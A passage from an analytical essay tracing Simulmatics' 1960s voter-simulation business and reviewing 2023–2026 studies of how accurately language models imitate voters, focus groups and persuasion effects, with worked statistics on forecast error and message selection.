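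Morgan, who had edited the reports, could have claimed a great deal for them, but he wrote only that they might have given "some psychological support" to strategists who already agreed with their conclusions. That seems about right. If the reports reassured anyone, it may have been Robert Kennedy, since he had opposed raising religion in West Virginia and was now asking about it again. This is a guess, though, and by August he also had a 22-point primary victory to reassure him.

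### How the public found out

People in the party had objected to the project before it began. In 1959 Greenfield sent his proposal to Newton Minow, an adviser to Stevenson, who forwarded it to a colleague, commenting that it could not work, was immoral and should be illegal. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the other two, since a machine that cannot predict voters is not much of a threat to them. Later critics of the company have tended to argue either that the machine did not work or that it was wrong to use it.

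The public learned of the simulation in late December 1960, when *Harper's Magazine* printed Morgan's article. Mnookin (2020), in *Before Google and Facebook*, calls it "a hacky publicity stunt". Morgan appeared in the magazine as a freelance writer, but he was a friend of Greenfield's and had worked on the reports he described. Within a few months he had a share in the company and the title of information manager.

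The article caused a good deal of alarm. A wire service told newspapers across the country about "a secretly designed robot campaign strategist", and others wrote of a secret weapon, whose effect the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* calls overstated. Mnookin thinks the scandal briefly threatened the legitimacy of Kennedy's presidency before it had started. He connects the reaction with fears of communist brainwashing and of automation, which had nothing to do with how well the model worked. Morgan's article was more careful than the coverage of it. He doubted that the reports had changed anything, and he asked whether traditions of privacy could survive the search for more and more data.

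Kennedy's speeches would have looked the same whether the advice in them came from Harris, Sorensen or an IBM 704, so nobody had detected the simulation by watching the campaign. It became public because someone close to the company stood to gain from revealing it.

Greenfield did gain from the outcry. According to The New Republic, he thought there was no such thing as bad publicity, and a few months later the company had a new set of corporate clients. He sold its shares to the public in 1961, at a time when the supposed beneficiary of the company's most famous achievement denied it and the company's own publicist doubted it.

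The alarm returned in 1964 with Eugene Burdick's novel *The 480*. Burdick, a political scientist, had worked for Greenfield in 1956 and turned down an offer to join Simulmatics. In the novel, Republican insiders inspired by the Kennedy campaign hire a company called Simulation Enterprises to get their candidate elected. The publisher put a punched card on the jacket and asked in advertisements, "Which category have they put you in?" James Gleick writes, in an essay reproduced by *(Roughly) Daily*, that Burdick used the company's confidential reports directly in his prose. The *New York Times*'s reviewer still found the plot implausible.

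In his preface, Burdick called the researchers "innocent and well-intentioned people who work with slide rules and calculating machines", and thought they might remake American politics without realising it. As Lepore explains his argument to Data & Society, Burdick objected to sorting voters as much as to simulating them. If each type of voter gets its own message, nobody hears what a candidate proposes for everyone, and people stop voting with the common good in mind. This is a serious objection to tailored campaigning, but it does not describe what happened with Kennedy, whom the company advised on a single position to take nationally.

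### The method outside presidential politics

Greenfield's business plan assumed that a model which could predict votes could predict other behaviour too. Lepore points out that voting was the natural place to begin because democracy "generates its own data", in the form of election returns, a census and decades of opinion polls. The researchers could get most of this data without paying to collect it. The company's later contracts moved steadily into areas where less data of this kind was available.

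Election-night reporting should have been the easiest of them, because the company had real votes to work from as well as historical patterns. Krook reports that it had contracts with the *New York Times* to predict the 1962 midterm elections and the 1964 presidential election. It promised to interpret the returns as they arrived, much as Univac had done in 1952. Predictions could be checked within hours, which is rare in this field, but this did not help the company. Mnookin quotes a post-mortem that called the 1962 result "a completely disorganised shambles". According to Digital Trends, the *Times* cancelled its contract for 1964 after faulty trial runs before the election.

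That was a bad year to lose such a client, because the company had built its data bank specifically for presidential elections. Irving Kristol, a political writer who later became a leading neoconservative, described Simulmatics in 1964 as "a struggling little company" that had found it hard to make ends meet since working for Kennedy.

Simulmatics had also looked to advertising for business. Greenfield told manufacturers that he could build consumer profiles modeled on the voter types, and the company advised Colgate-Palmolive and the pet-food maker Ralston Purina. However, no public archive recorded who bought which products. Advertising agencies had some of that information and did not want to share it. BBDO, one of the largest, built its own model instead. Agencies that already had the data needed only the idea, which Morgan's article had made famous. Lepore adds that computers were still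 too slow and expensive for the business to be profitable.

### Vietnam

From the mid-1960s, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied 70 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Pool had consulted for the government for years and believed that behavioural science could help stop insurgencies before they began. Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon and set out to measure how well the military was winning over the South Vietnamese.

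This time the company had no archive of fifty surveys to draw on, so it had to collect all the data itself, and it did this badly. Staff wrote long questionnaires in English and hired Vietnamese interpreters to put them to villagers. The questions made little sense in translation, and the company did not tell the interpreters what the research was for. The New Republic writes that none of the Americans working in Saigon seemed willing or able to learn Vietnamese, and that some managers spent more time building lavish premises than on research.

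One project was meant to find out how villagers' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour changed when they got television sets. A randomised experiment that gave sets to some villages and not to others could have answered that. But ARPA's reviewers saw a study that tried to cover every aspect of Vietnamese life, and Lepore writes that it looked to some of them like "a way to study nothing at all".

The Defense Department ended the work in 1967, amid allegations of negligence and even fraud. One ARPA assessment said of the company that "it appears more a sham". This is weaker evidence against simulating voters than it may seem, because the Saigon office did hardly any simulation. It failed to collect reliable answers from real people, whereas in 1960 the company had used answers that Gallup and Roper had already collected.

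### Riots, protests and bankruptcy

The company then turned to unrest in American cities. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a neighbour of Pool's who later became a senator, joined as a consultant and secured a job in Rochester, New York, where the company undertook to predict riots. It issued "an unqualified prediction of violence to occur about 11 P.M." on Sunday, 23 July 1967. It is unclear whether a riot took place, but Simulmatics insisted that one had and that the presence of police had defused it. This explanation made the prediction almost impossible to disprove, because the company could count a riot as confirmation and credit a quiet night to the police. Its advice to Kennedy was similarly hard to test. He did roughly what it recommended and won, but there is no way to know whether he would have won if he had done something else.

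President Johnson's commission on the riots, known as the Kerner Commission after its chairman, gave the company the more modest task of finding out how the news media had covered the violence and what residents thought of the coverage. The staff coded television film and newspaper pages from fifteen cities onto punch cards and interviewed 567 Black and 191 white residents.

This was closer to what Abelson later wished for, a record of what people had seen. But the staff left out radio, an important source of news for Black residents, and ignored the sound on the television film. They also defined their categories narrowly. A shot of a burning building counted as riot action only if it showed someone lighting the fire, so the finding that under 5 per cent of the footage showed rioting depended heavily on the definition. The commission used part of the work in its report, according to GPB.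 It concluded, without needing a simulation, that discrimination and inequality had caused the unrest.

At MIT, students demonstrated against Pool over the war, and his colleague, the linguist Noam Chomsky, attacked his Vietnam research in print in 1969. Most of the scientists who had helped found Simulmatics opposed the war and had refused to go to Vietnam. By then the company had lost its largest customer and could no longer offer clients a respectable connection with academic science. It went bankrupt in 1970, a failure Lepore attributes to scarce data, weak models and slow computers.

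### Lepore's claim and the reviewers' objections

Despite that record, Lepore (2020), in *IF THEN*, places Simulmatics at the start of modern politics. She writes that the company targeted voters, manipulated consumers and destabilised politics decades before Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, and calls its scientists the "long-dead grandfathers" of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Some historians broadly agree. Mari (2021), in *If Then*, considers the company a pioneer in using algorithms to target voters and says that it helped to elect Kennedy.

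Parts of this go beyond the evidence. The 1960 reports did not pick out any voters to receive a message, and there is little sign that the company manipulated anybody, with the possible exception of *Harper's* readers. Lepore gives a more defensible version to Data & Society, saying she is interested in how far "everything the company did badly has since been done well". On this view, the company matters because its founders were early to the idea of collecting data on behaviour, building a model and selling the predictions.

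Kramer, in *History Does Not Compute*, defends the book along these lines, as a history of ideas rather than of a business. He also identifies a line of influence through Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Many historians see Brand as the link between the 1960s counterculture and the culture of the internet. Kramer notes that Brand read Pool enthusiastically in the 1980s, and that Pool's later books became key texts for the technology libertarians of the 1990s. This is good evidence of Pool's influence but weaker evidence of the People Machine's, because those books were about communications technology and its freedom from regulation, and Pool could have written them without ever meeting Greenfield.

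Among the reviewers who object, Mnookin argues that the company failed at almost everything it tried and so cannot support Lepore's argument, though he shares her worries about the present. Krook complains that long stretches of the book are general political history in which the company barely appears, and wonders whether Lepore lacked material. That seems unlikely, as she describes working through hundreds of boxes of papers. The more serious difficulty is the "bluster and nonsense" that Lepore warns the company's promoters left in the archive. A historian who relies on such records will find it easier to establish what the promoters promised than what they delivered.

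MIT Technology Review's *The long, complicated history of “people analytics”* rejects the comparison with Cambridge Analytica and describes Simulmatics as an effort by Democrats to catch up with Republican advertising. Greenfield's career supports this reading, since he was an advertising man whose candidate had lost twice to a party that was better at advertising.

A resemblance between Simulmatics and its supposed descendants does not show that it led to them. Lepore would need to trace people, methods or customers from Simulmatics to those companies. The clearest case of such a link is probably multilevel regression and poststratification, a statistical method, but pollsters use it mainly to measure opinion.

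The tools that changed how campaigns reach voters seem to have come from outside Simulmatics. In *SimPolitics*, McKelvey (2026) recalls a 1972 book, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, that mentioned Simulmatics in a footnote and then covered databases and direct mail, which were the more impressive uses of a computer at the time. Simulmatics could estimate what low-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest thought, but its data bank held anonymous survey answers and no addresses, while a campaign with a mailing list could send those women a letter.

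## How accurately language models imitate voter types

The 1960 model could simulate answers only to questions that Gallup or Roper had already asked, and only for its 480 voter types. A campaign can use an LLM to generate an answer to any question for any voter it can describe. How closely these answers match those of real voters depends partly on the information the campaign supplies, which can range from a line of census facts to the transcript of a long interview.

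### From a few traits to a long interview

The simplest way to simulate a voter is to give a language model a persona, a short description of a person, before asking the question. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, used personas that gave little more than age, sex, race and state. They took 1,000 personas for each of nine states from a collection that follows census figures. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how each person would vote in the 2024 presidential election and counted the answers.

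A synthetic population is a large set of personas whose traits occur in the same combinations as in the real electorate. The census does not record party, and surveys that do interview too few people in most states. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore used iterative proportional fitting. Suppose a national survey of 100 people contains 30 Democratic women, 20 Republican women, 20 Democratic men and 30 Republican men. In one state, the sexes are equal in number, but 60 per cent of people are Republicans. Multiplying the Republican figures by 1.2 and the Democratic figures by 0.8 gives the right party totals, but leaves 48 women and 52 men. A second adjustment corrects the balance of the sexes but slightly changes the party totals. The computer alternates between the two adjustments until both sets of totals are close enough to the state's, which gives an estimate of how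 many Republican women live there.

Zhang and colleagues did this in every state for sex, race, age, ideology and party. They then drew matching people from a pool of a million Twitter users, each with thirty real posts. Software had estimated these users' traits from the posts.

Simulmatics weighted its voter types state by state in much the same way, but a synthetic population can have far more types. The table used in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a test by the American survey company Verasight, has 21 million cells, or about a dozen adults per cell. Simulmatics could not divide voters so finely because it needed interviews to fill its cells.

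An LLM can produce a figure for a voter type even if nobody of that type has ever answered a survey. A campaign can also add a trait that no survey table includes, such as having given birth in a hospital that has since closed, by describing it in words. But the campaign can't check where the figure came from, whereas an analyst in 1960 could at least look up how many people had answered a question and in which year.

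A digital twin needs far more information, all of it about one real person. Li and Yao describe how Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and used the interviews to predict their answers to other questions. Li and Yao's own test of opinions on health care suggests why this might work. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 33 facts about each of 100 people who had taken a Pew survey, then asked it to predict whether each person thought modern medical treatments were worth the cost. Respondents split 51 to 49 on the question, and the model was right 59 per cent of the time. With 30 more facts about each person's health habits and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 75 per cent.

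Adding detail to a persona helps less if the detail is invented. When Li and Yao used personas to which another LLM had added plausible jobs, incomes and family circumstances, GPT-4.1 called five of nine states correctly, down from eight, and its predicted Democratic share rose in all nine. A campaign that asks a chatbot to imagine a voter's life may therefore get a less accurate forecast, even if the character is more convincing.

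### The first results and the first objections

Much of this work follows Argyle and colleagues (2023), who wrote descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They gave the descriptions to GPT-3, an early LLM, and compared its predictions with how those people had voted. Verasight reports that 90 per cent of the predictions matched, while *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. These are different measures, so both figures may be right.

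A score of 90 per cent needs a baseline for comparison. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so if a description includes the person's party, simply predicting a vote for that party would also do well, without any AI. Later researchers concentrated on the more interesting claim that simulated answers varied with people's traits in much the same way as real ones.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises Santurkar and colleagues (2023) as finding that the opinions LLMs express are closer to those of some demographic groups than others. Verasight says simulation works much better for majority groups, especially white people. This is a problem for campaigns, which would most like a substitute for polls of small minorities, because ordinary polls have the least data on them.

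Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies. On average, its answers were close to the real ones, but they varied much less from person to person. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), nearly half of the estimated relationships between a trait and an opinion differed significantly from those in the human data, and a third of those had the opposite sign. If rural women like the hospital plan more than rural men do, a campaign relying on a reversed result would send the letters to the men. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so a campaign that used simulated voters to track opinion could mistake a change in the software for a change in the electorate.

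### Why a past election may test memory

An LLM's training text usually includes results, polls and commentary from elections held before its training ended. If a researcher asks the model how suburban women in Georgia voted in 2020, it may repeat what newspapers reported afterwards. If so, a good score is weak evidence of how well it would predict a future election.

The simulation in *ElectionSim* gave the right winner of the 2020 presidential election in 47 of 51 contests (the fifty states and Washington, D.C.). Copying the results from 2016 would have given the right winner in 46. The simulation's voter pool also included Twitter posts up to 29 December 2020, eight weeks after the vote, so some simulated voters may have been based on posts that discussed the result.

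*A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also tested simulated voters on the 2020 election, using 330,000 synthetic personas. When GPT-4o was given only demographic traits, its estimates of states' vote shares were off by a weighted average of 22.8 points. Information about the candidates reduced the error to 15 points. Asking the model to infer each persona's ideology before predicting the vote reduced it to 5.2 points, and the model got nine of eleven swing states right. Yu and colleagues warn that this result may reflect recall. The large error with demographic traits alone suggests that GPT-4o was not simply reproducing the known result, but a researcher who knows the right answer can also keep revising a method until it produces that answer.

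Li and Yao avoided the problem by using a model whose training text ended in June 2024 to predict that November's election. The model called eight of nine states correctly, one more than copying the 2020 map would have. But it gave the Democrat, Kamala Harris, 98.2 per cent of the vote in California and Donald Trump none, while the real figures were 58.7 and 38.5. Counting correctly called states is a very lenient way to score a simulation, since an error of almost 40 points in the largest state did not lower the model's score.

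### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

Verasight ran a much better test in November 2026. The company extended its simulation to 14 competitive Senate elections and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote. To make them, it adjusted its table of 21 million cells to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas per state. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the resulting margins with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day it fixed the forecasts.

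| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the two-party margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

A root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. These are errors in the gap between two candidates, so an error of 8.3 points means each candidate's share is off by about 4 points.

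The simulation was worse than the polls on every line of the table, but most of the difference comes from its lean. With the average lean removed, the scatter between races is about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 points for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). With only 14 races, a gap of less than a point could easily be chance. To find the closest of these states, a party needs the races in the right order more than it needs exact margins, and the simulation was not far behind the polls in ordering them.

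The lean may come partly from using a past election as the baseline, as Simulmatics did when it started some of its equations from Eisenhower's landslide. Verasight matched its voters to the electorate of 2024, when the Republicans won the presidency, but in 2026 the Democrats gained nine Senate seats. The polls had the same lean, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison was also made at a fairly favorable time, five weeks before an election. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, the Newsweek journalist Sam Stevenson (2026) looked at final polls in six toss-up Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points and Emerson by 7.2. These are plain averages for different races, so they are not directly comparable with Verasight's figures, but they show how accurate a good late poll can be.

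Verasight compared segments of its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of a divide right, with a correlation of 0.79 across groups, but it made the divides too small. It was least accurate for young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding that nothing can replace them. It also designed the simulation it tested, and a company that sells simulated voters might have built a more accurate one. But Verasight could not influence the election results, and it has published findings that favour simulation.

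In June, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) described Verasight's attempt to build the strongest synthetic population it could, although their paper is titled *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They drew 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The model's estimates came within 2.1 points of real surveys on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting for Congress, about as close as a second poll of the same size would come. The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the error on awareness of recent events in Venezuela was 12.8 points.

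Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample reduces chance error in a poll of real people, but here the model made the same mistakes about the additional people. An earlier Verasight test of 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects, had an average error of 14.5 points.

These results weaken the main advantage that LLMs seem to have over the 1960 table, which is that a campaign can ask them questions no pollster has asked. The models do best on questions that pollsters have asked thousands of times, which a campaign could answer from existing polls.

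### Tests by others

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), at Amsterdam and Oxford, simulated the 2026 House elections with personas that had life stories, memories of events and, in some cases, exposure to news. *Polling Without People* reports a simulated Democratic margin of 18.7 points, when the polling average was 8.7. They compared their estimate with polls rather than results, and polls in the Senate races understated the Democrats, so the real error may have been less than 10 points. Still, their simulation leaned towards the Democrats and Verasight's towards the Republicans. A campaign can't correct for a known bias if its direction depends on who built the simulation.

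Chen and colleagues compared four LLMs with a simple lookup table, a comparison that most earlier studies left out. They gave the LLMs the traits of real respondents and had them predict each person's answers. The table returns the most common answer among people with the same traits, which is roughly the Simulmatics method with better data. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time and the best LLM tied with it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2 per cent. On questions about values from 63 countries, the table scored 38.8 per cent and no LLM reached 28 per cent. The table's great limitation is that it works only for questions that real people have already been asked.

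When Chen and colleagues, in the same study, asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, most of the models reproduced the overall spread of American opinion almost exactly. An LLM can therefore estimate a country's opinions fairly accurately even when it predicts individual people's answers no better than a lookup table.

Digital twins have not clearly solved this. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that surveys of twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, among other groups. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) describes another study in which twins did not replicate the views of the people they copied. The survey platform Prolific tested increasingly detailed personas, up to full interview transcripts, against answers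 from 996 Americans. Its researchers recommend simulation only for exploratory work, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Pew and Prolific both depend on real respondents, so the academic tests deserve more weight on the general question, but their results are similar.

### Segments that come out too alike or too different

A targeted campaign most needs to know how segments differ, but tests have produced conflicting results on how well simulation reproduces those differences. Verasight found the simulated differences too small, while Chen and colleagues found them two to four times too large. In Chen and colleagues' data, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*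 (Smith, 2026) also describes exaggeration in Pew's results, with some answers appearing almost universal.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bisbee and colleagues found too little variation between individuals, which can occur alongside large gaps between groups. If every simulated Democrat gives one answer and every simulated Republican gives another, the simulation understates the variation within each party and exaggerates the gap between them.

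The subject of the question probably matters as well. Democrats and Republicans vote very differently, so a model has little room to exaggerate that gap, but it has much more room to exaggerate the small difference in their confidence in banks. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) supports this explanation. It tested three leading LLMs against ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics and found that they compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

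The way researchers build personas may partly explain why simulated partisans split too evenly. In Verasight's June test, simulated Democrats and Republicans both came out too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points, but simulated Black voters did not. Separate statistical models had assigned each persona a party, an ideology and a past vote, so some Democrats may have been given conservative views and a vote for Trump. Race came directly from census records, so it was not subject to this kind of error. If this conjecture is right, better data on party would help more than a better LLM.

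Either error can spoil a targeting plan. Suppose the Senate candidate will send the hospital letter to any segment in which at least 65 per cent support the plan. Actual support is 70 per cent among rural women and 50 per cent among suburban men. If the simulated figures are 64 and 56, the two groups are in the right order, but the campaign doesn't send the women the letter. Now suppose that actual support is 61 per cent among the women and 59 per cent among the men, and the simulated figures are 80 and 40. The campaign sends the letter to the women, although their actual support is below 65 per cent, and treats the two groups as very different when they are only two points apart.

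Chen and colleagues measured how often exaggeration would lead to bad decisions by checking whether the models correctly identified the segment that held an attitude most strongly. The models picked the wrong segment in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. Ratto found that the models' estimates for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, so a campaign that ignored segments would have had better information on those questions.

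Voting is an easier case, and Verasight's correlation of 0.79 suggests that simulated voters would usually predict the correct side of a divide. But they are least accurate for the voters a campaign most needs to understand. A campaign can predict how a committed Republican will vote without a simulation. Young people, independents and past non-voters are harder to predict from party and past behaviour, and they include many of the people Abelson had in mind when he wrote that unexplained variance decides elections. Ratto also found larger errors for people with low incomes or less education, who would include many of the rural women in the hospital example.

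### When a party may rely on a simulated focus group

Parties also use simulated voters in focus groups, which usually bring together six to ten people to discuss a subject while researchers watch. Software can now play every participant. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a party may use a simulated group, based on the group's purpose, the consequences of being wrong and how much real data the simulated participants are built on.

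Novelli and colleagues say a party that wants to learn how people make sense of an issue by talking about it must use human beings, however good the simulation and however low the stakes. LLMs tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, drift out of character and suppress minority views, so a simulated discussion may leave out the disagreement the party wanted to observe. Claudio Novelli told Tech Policy Press that models imitate average behaviour well but are poor at imitating outliers, who can be important in politics because they change other people's minds.

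The rules allow the party to use simulation, within limits, to compare messages or positions, although predicting what voters think is a different task from predicting what will influence them. A chatbot playing an invented persona is acceptable for an internal brainstorming session. Decisions with greater consequences require simulated participants based more firmly on real data. For the riskiest decisions, such as Novelli's example of whether to enter an alliance with another party, simulation may suggest what to test, but the party should check the result with real people before acting. He considers synthetic populations the best compromise for most purposes, because digital twins require a lot of computing and raise legal problems over personal data.

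The rule about purpose and the requirement to check important decisions with real people are both sensible. The rule about data is less well supported, because it assumes that adding real information makes a simulation more trustworthy. It did in Li and Yao's test on health care, but when Verasight added voting records and opinions on tariffs to its personas, some estimates improved and others got worse. Morris, Leff and Enns conclude in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* that such additions can reduce accuracy. A party would do better to judge a simulation by how accurate it has been on similar questions than by how much data went into it.

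Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction keeps commissioning simulations until one supports its position. Parties can misuse human focus groups too, but recruiting a new group takes time and money, while rerunning a simulated one takes minutes. Novelli and colleagues recommend paying attention to who commissions the work, who sees the raw output and who decides between conflicting results. All of these questions would have applied to Greenfield's report on Black voters, whose conclusion he had in mind from the start.

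## Whether simulated voters can pick the better message

The Senate candidate now has two drafts of the hospital letter for rural women. One opens with the fifty-mile drive to the nearest maternity ward, and the other opens with the jobs a town loses when its ward closes. Forty-one per cent of these women support the candidate. Suppose a very large experiment would find 43 per cent support among women who get the first letter and 42 per cent among those who get the second.

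The campaign tries two simulations instead. The first puts support at 51 per cent without a letter, 53 per cent after the first letter and 52 per cent after the second. Every figure is ten points too high, but the differences between them are correct, so the campaign sends the right letter. The second simulation correctly puts support without a letter at 41 per cent, but gives 42 for the first letter and 44 for the second, so the campaign sends the weaker one. A comparison with polls would have favoured the second simulation. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

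A letter's effects are also harder to predict than voters' opinions, because nobody has polled these women about a letter the campaign wrote yesterday. The campaign is looking for a difference of a point or two between much larger numbers. Since LLMs tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, a simulated voter may also be persuaded by a letter that a real voter would throw away.

### Predicted effects against measured ones

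The broadest test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues first released as a working paper in 2024. They gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials, had it answer as many kinds of people would, and used the difference in its average answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated .85 with the measured effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

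*Nature* published a later version in 2026. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate hardly affects the choice between letters, because doubling every effect leaves their order unchanged, but it can badly mislead a campaign deciding whether to send a letter at all. If the campaign expects four extra supporters per hundred letters and gets two, each supporter costs twice as much as planned.

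Some of these experiments may have been described in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation stayed high for studies unpublished at the time. A more serious problem for campaigns is that the archive mixes very different experiments. Some treatments move people a lot and others hardly at all, and a model can score well by telling these apart. A campaign's ten drafts are all about hospitals, so their effects are probably similar. Suppose that effects vary three times as much across the archive as among the drafts, and that the model's errors are the same size in both. A correlation of .85 across the archive would then fall to 1/√(1 + 9 × (1/0.85² − 1)), or about .47, among the drafts. The *Nature* version adds 15 megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, much as a campaign would. The correlations there were lower, which hints at such a drop, though they were still comparable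 to those of pooled experts.

GPT-4 also did well at predicting the results of a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report in *Can large language models help predict results* that its forecasts correlated at .89 with the measured effects, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was .07. Given that improvement, current models may well be better than GPT-4, but a campaign can't assume that one model's score applies to another.

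Field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life, are closer to a real campaign. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used an LLM to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. It was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are central to many campaigns. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

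Memorization is an even bigger worry with *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025), which reran a famous Facebook experiment on voter turnout with 20,000 simulated users. A message showing which friends had voted raised turnout more than a plain reminder did, as it had among real users, but the simulated effects were the wrong size. With only two messages to rank, random guessing would get the order right half the time.

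Training a model on past experiments may improve its predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for completely new studies were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers. This makes the model more realistic, but the two simulations of the hospital letter show that a more realistic model can still choose the wrong letter.

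### How well professionals guess

Without a simulation or an experiment, a campaign relies on the judgement of its staff and consultants. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 real messages on 21 issues, from cannabis to border security, and measured their effects in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Neither experience nor expertise on the issue improved the predictions.

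The measured effects were noisy. The experiment yielded 67,215 answers, or about 350 per message if the groups were equal in size. If the results were percentages near 50, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of almost four percentage points. Noise like that can make any forecaster look less accurate, so practitioners may have somewhat more skill than the result suggests, but it would not explain why they did no better than the public.

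This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the .87 that Lippert and colleagues' experts achieved, because combining many forecasts cancels out individual mistakes and the experts were predicting a different kind of study. A campaign usually hears from only a few consultants about messages on one issue. An LLM wouldn't necessarily beat those consultants at their own task. GPT-4 matched people on tasks that people did well, and nobody seems to have published a test in which a model ranks the same 172 messages. Campaigns may not need to choose between the two, since Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

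### What a better guess is worth

Even fairly inaccurate predictions can be useful. Suppose a campaign has K messages whose true persuasion effects are normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and its predictions correlate r with those effects. Rescale the predictions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If predictions and effects are jointly normal, a message with a predicted score of z has an expected effect of μ + r × s × z. The highest of K independent scores is m on average, where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. So the message with the highest score has an expected effect of μ + r × s × m, while a message picked at random has an expected effect of μ. The value of selection is the difference:

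gain = r × s × m

For ten messages, m is about 1.54, so if s is 1 point and r is .5, the gain is 0.77 points. If a random message would win over 2 women in 100, the selected one would win over nearly 2.8. These numbers, like the gains in the table, are illustrative and assume that s is 1 point.

| Correlation of predictions with true effects (r) | Gain from 2 messages | Gain from 10 messages | Gain from 100 messages |
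|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.06 points | 0.15 points | 0.25 points |
| .50 | 0.28 points | 0.77 points | 1.25 points |
| .85 | 0.48 points | 1.31 points | 2.13 points |

An LLM can write ninety more drafts in minutes, but ninety rewordings of one letter probably differ less in their effects than ten letters by different people. That would make s smaller, and the gain would be less than the last column shows.

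Campaigns' own experiments give a rough idea of s. In 2018 and 2020 the testing company Swayable ran 146 randomised survey experiments on video ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The average ad changed vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and by 0.8 points in the presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects (s) were about 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points. Choosing among ten ads with an r of .5 would have gained roughly 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. Participants answered online straight after watching the ad, so the gains on election day would probably be smaller.

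The same experiments suggest that r could be low in a new election. Researchers coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion and other features, and found that almost none consistently predicted success. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not associated with them in 2020. An LLM trained on past campaigns may have learned what used to work, a problem similar to the one Abelson described with issue clusters.

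Tests on real voters are imperfect too, and the formula lets us compare them with simulations. If a campaign shows each message to n people and about half of them support the candidate, each result has a standard error of 50/√n points. If s is 1 point, the correlation between the results and the true effects is 1/√(1 + 2,500/n), which is .5 when n is about 830. A simulation with an r of .5 would then be as useful for choosing among ten messages as a test on about 8,300 voters. With an r of .1, it would be as useful as a test on about 250. The case for simulation therefore depends heavily on r, which few campaigns will know for their own messages.

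### A different message for each segment

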